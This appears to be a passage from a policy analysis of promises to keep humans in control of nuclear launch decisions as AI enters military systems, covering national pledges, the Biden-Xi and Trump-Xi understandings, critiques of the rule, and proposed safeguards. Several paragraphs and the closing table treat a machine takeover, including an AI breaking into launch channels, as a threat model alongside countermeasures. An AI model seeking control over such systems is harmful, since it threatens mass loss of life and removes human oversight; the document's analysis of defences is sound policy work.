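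| October 2022 | United States | A human in the loop for informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use | Policy review, which a later president can replace |
| November 2024 | United States, China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Understanding between two leaders |
| December 2024 | US Congress | AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions | Law, as a statement of policy |
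| November 2025 | China | Humans take "ultimate responsibility", and weapons stay under human control | White paper |
| Late 2025 | UN General Assembly | Human control where states add AI to nuclear command systems | Recommendation |
| February 2026 | India | Nuclear decisions "will remain under human control" | Speech at the Conference on Disarmament |
| May 2026 | United States | A human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions | National report |
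| 2026 | Russia | Human involvement and judgement play "a decisive role" | National report |

Pakistan has also said that it supports the principle, which makes seven of the nine nuclear-armed states. The exceptions are Israel, which does not admit to having nuclear weapons, and North Korea. A 2022 North Korean law provides for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an enemy attack endangers the command system. That may mean officers carrying out a prepared plan rather than a machine firing, but the law does not commit North Korea to leaving the decision with a leader.

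The promises cover different things. Biden and Xi spoke of the decision to use nuclear weapons, while Congress referred to carrying it out. The American, British and French wording is the broadest, because "informing" a decision could include the sensors, software and briefings used to warn a president that an attack is under way. The British strategy of June 2022 promises only "political control", which might allow a good deal of automation below the prime minister.

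None of this is a treaty. Shanahan notes that the three-power paper of 2022 does not mention AI, and that an American draft of an international declaration on military AI contained the same sentence about nuclear weapons before it was removed. The final version does not mention nuclear weapons. Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025, which Congress passed, uses the word "should" and sets no penalty. A stricter bill from 2023 would have barred the government from spending money on an autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it as a separate law.

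International meetings have had mixed results. At a 2024 summit in South Korea, governments including the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan endorsed a document that called human control over nuclear decisions "especially crucial". Neither the United States nor China joined the declaration at the next summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in 2026, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. The nonbinding UN General Assembly resolution of late 2025 passed by a large majority, but the United States and Russia voted against it. Both governments endorse human control in their own documents, so they presumably objected to something other than the basic idea.

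Russia also opposes writing phrases such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that they have no clear definition in international law. This objection leaves Russia free to do as it likes, but it has some merit. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI-nuclear nexus* (2025) finds no shared understanding of "human in the loop", "human control" or several related terms, and describes this as an obstacle to agreement.

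### Biden, Trump and Xi

The nearest thing to a deal between rivals is the understanding Biden and Xi reached in Lima in November 2024. The White House said they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as quoted in Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024). A month earlier, the Biden administration had prohibited using AI to bypass existing nuclear launch protocols. According to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, China had resisted making a public declaration until the Lima meeting, and had reportedly refused for months to hold any nuclear arms talks.

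The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024) reports that Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, presented the agreement partly as proof that the two countries could manage risks together while competing. It also reports that the agreement did not arise from a fear that either country was about to give AI control.

President Trump's dealings with Xi have produced more meetings on AI and less text on nuclear weapons. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a regular AI dialogue and open a channel for reporting AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) adds that their armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. These arrangements are more like the hotline than a ban, because they help people ask what has happened without changing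 either country's machines.

The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said on television that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him saying that "SI", the administration's term for AI, should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Taken literally, this is much broader than the 2024 understanding because it also covers conventional war.

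Neither government published a text containing the agreement to keep humans in charge of military AI. In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and make sure it "always remains under human control". He does not mention weapons or military decisions there, and the account presents this as his view of what both sides should do, not as something they had agreed. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump also rejected global regulation of AI on the day of the talks.

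Bessent may have described the conversation accurately. But an official checking in five years what the leaders had promised would find no agreed text, and could not tell which actions count as "major" or what a person has to do to be "involved". The sentence from Lima is still the one to rely on for nuclear weapons.

### Why the rule may not be enough

If governments keep the promise, they will not delegate a launch to a machine. This also removes the easiest route to a machine takeover, in which people hand over the missiles. The promise cannot stop a machine that breaks in, as the Entity does, but the codes and crews that keep a human in the loop might still stop it.

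The rule does not prevent a mistaken launch. A president could follow it completely and still fire because a faulty computer reported missiles that did not exist. The false warnings of 1979 and 1980 did not violate the rule, and neither did the military's plan to board the Chinese ship. The Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* therefore calls the rule necessary but "woefully insufficient".

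Shanahan thinks the agreement on this point distracts from a harder problem. AI may give leaders false confidence in what they are seeing, and they may not know that AI was involved. A mistake by software outside nuclear command, such as a program that picks out objects in drone footage or an analyst's chatbot, could end up supporting a recommendation to the president. In a crisis, there may be no time to trace the mistake to its source. Shanahan adds that an adversary could plant such mistakes, for example with a faked recording of a leader.

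An example with invented figures shows how little a rule requiring a human in the loop can guarantee. Suppose that ten serious false warnings occur, and that officers who can compare the separate sensors have a 99% chance of recognising each one. The chance that they miss at least one is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10%. Now suppose that new software merges the sensors into a single verdict, and that officers who see only the verdict recognise a false warning 80% of the time. The chance of missing at least one becomes 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. A person makes every decision in both cases. Merging the data is not always a mistake, because better software might produce far fewer false warnings, but a government could not find out which situation it was in by checking that a human was in the loop.

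The broad American wording could answer much of this criticism if governments took the word "informing" seriously, because they would then have to put a person in control of each critical step that leads to the president's briefing. But nobody has settled what control means at these steps. An officer who examines the raw data has control, and one who forwards a summary he cannot check probably does not, although both could appear on an organisation chart as the human in the loop. The Arms Control Association found in July 2026 that the major nuclear powers were not discussing how to implement or enforce the principle.

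Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a state is keeping its word. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, lists the difficulty of verification among the things any policy on the subject has to recognise. A satellite can count silos, but it can't show whether a person or a program sends the launch order. Even an honest government could find it hard to judge whether Perimeter complies. An officer in a bunker has to fire its command rockets, so the system arguably satisfies the sentence Biden and Xi agreed on, even though sensors and software first determine whether the decision passes to him.

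### Why it may be worth having anyway

Defenders of the rule can cite the same false warnings. In each case somebody had doubts and was free to act on them, while equipment working as designed would have passed the error on. Labels on AI-made reports, independent sensors and extra minutes to decide are useless without a person who is allowed to say no. On this view, the critics have described what that person needs but have not given a reason to do without one.

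The value of that person depends on how good the alternative is, and AI is improving quickly. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a discussion with former American officials, covers what happens when AI outperforms humans at tasks for which governments have insisted on a human in the loop. The rule allows a machine to advise a leader against a launch, and he would be foolish to ignore that advice if the machine became better than any officer at recognising a false warning. The rule only forbids the machine to launch without him. This is a disadvantage mainly in a decapitation attack, for which forces and successors that can survive are a safer answer than automation.

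People can also misuse the power to launch nuclear weapons. Singer argues that the use of these weapons will always come down to political leaders, and in *Dr. Strangelove* the attack is ordered by a mad general, Ripper, without a computer's involvement. Requiring a human decision doesn't protect against a reckless president. But it keeps other people in the sequence, such as warning staff, advisers and crews, who might notice that something is wrong and whom a fully automatic system would remove.

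The other main defence is that rivals have accepted it. In 2023, before the two presidents reached their understanding in Lima, one expert told Breaking Defense that nuclear command was an ideal subject for a first agreement, because "even the craziest dictator can probably agree" that AI should not control the weapons. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, in War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, call the Lima understanding a valuable first step and say much work remains.

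New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* criticizes the agreement between Biden and Xi as "low-hanging fruit", since fully autonomous nuclear weapons were not very likely anyway. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, helps explain why the agreement was easy to reach. He divides the safeguards of nuclear command into three kinds. *Integrity of command* makes sure that forces act only on genuine orders. *Containment* limits how much damage one compromised part can do. *Soundness of command* checks the orders themselves, for instance by requiring a second person's agreement. Leaders readily support integrity and containment, which protect their own control, but often resist checks on their orders.

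By this reasoning, a leader gives up nothing by promising to keep the launch decision in human hands, because he is the one who makes it. Leaders should not be expected to show the same enthusiasm for a rule that a president must wait, consult or obtain a second signature. The agreement in Lima is therefore weak evidence that the United States and China will agree on the measures that would do most to prevent a mistaken launch.

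The promise that a human will decide whether to launch nuclear weapons is easy to make, but it can still be useful. The British experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a government might one day gain something by threatening an automatic launch, and it would now have to break a public commitment to do so. An officer or official who receives a proposal for an automatic system can cite that commitment as a reason to refuse. These benefits are modest, but they require almost no sacrifice, and the critics do not propose giving them up. The main risk is that governments treat the promise as sufficient and answer every question about AI in nuclear command by repeating it.

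### Giving the person something to decide with

In *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), the Arms Control Association argues for agreements that turn the principle into working safeguards. As a practical start, Shanahan suggests that officials should have to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options, and that leaders should know what part AI played in the recommendations they receive.

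The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems* calls for every nuclear-armed state to carry out a new "fail-safe review", in which a government searches its own nuclear systems for ways an accident, a mistake or an intruder could lead to a launch. The review resembles the inquiry that followed the 1980 alarms, but it would take place before an alarm. It needs no treaty or foreign inspectors, so a government that distrusts its rivals can still do it. However, outsiders have to trust that government's account of the results.

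Lin recommends judging AI's risks as part of a country's whole nuclear posture. The same warning software is much more dangerous in a country that plans to launch on warning, so some of the measures in the table do not involve AI.

| Failure | Measure that addresses it | Does the rule that a person must decide help? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine takeover | Keep AI away from the channels that carry launch orders, and keep codes and crews between those channels and the weapons | Yes, if people would otherwise hand over control; less against a machine that breaks in | AI is spreading through connected military networks |
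| Delegated launch | A public ban on automatic launch, worded to cover systems like Perimeter | Yes, this is its main purpose | Outsiders cannot verify it |
| Forged order, by an intruder or insider | Coded locks, and a second source for any unexpected order | Partly, because a crew can stop to check | A government that fears blocked orders may loosen the locks |
| False warning | Independent sensors, advance notice of rocket launches, and a working line to the other capital | Only if the person can see evidence that conflicts with the warning | Merged data can hide the conflict |
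| Failed part or brittle software | Error checks, separate computers for tests, and fail-safe reviews | Very little, since it leaves the fault in place | Repairs are slow, and reviewers cannot foresee every condition |
| Automation bias | Disclosure of AI's part in a report, a second check of the original evidence, and training in the underlying task | No, it depends on the judgement that the bias weakens | Checking takes time that the software was meant to save |
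| Too little time to decide | Forces and communications that survive an attack, and a policy of waiting | No, a person with three minutes still satisfies it | Leaders resist limits on their choices, and some planners think a fast reply deters attack |
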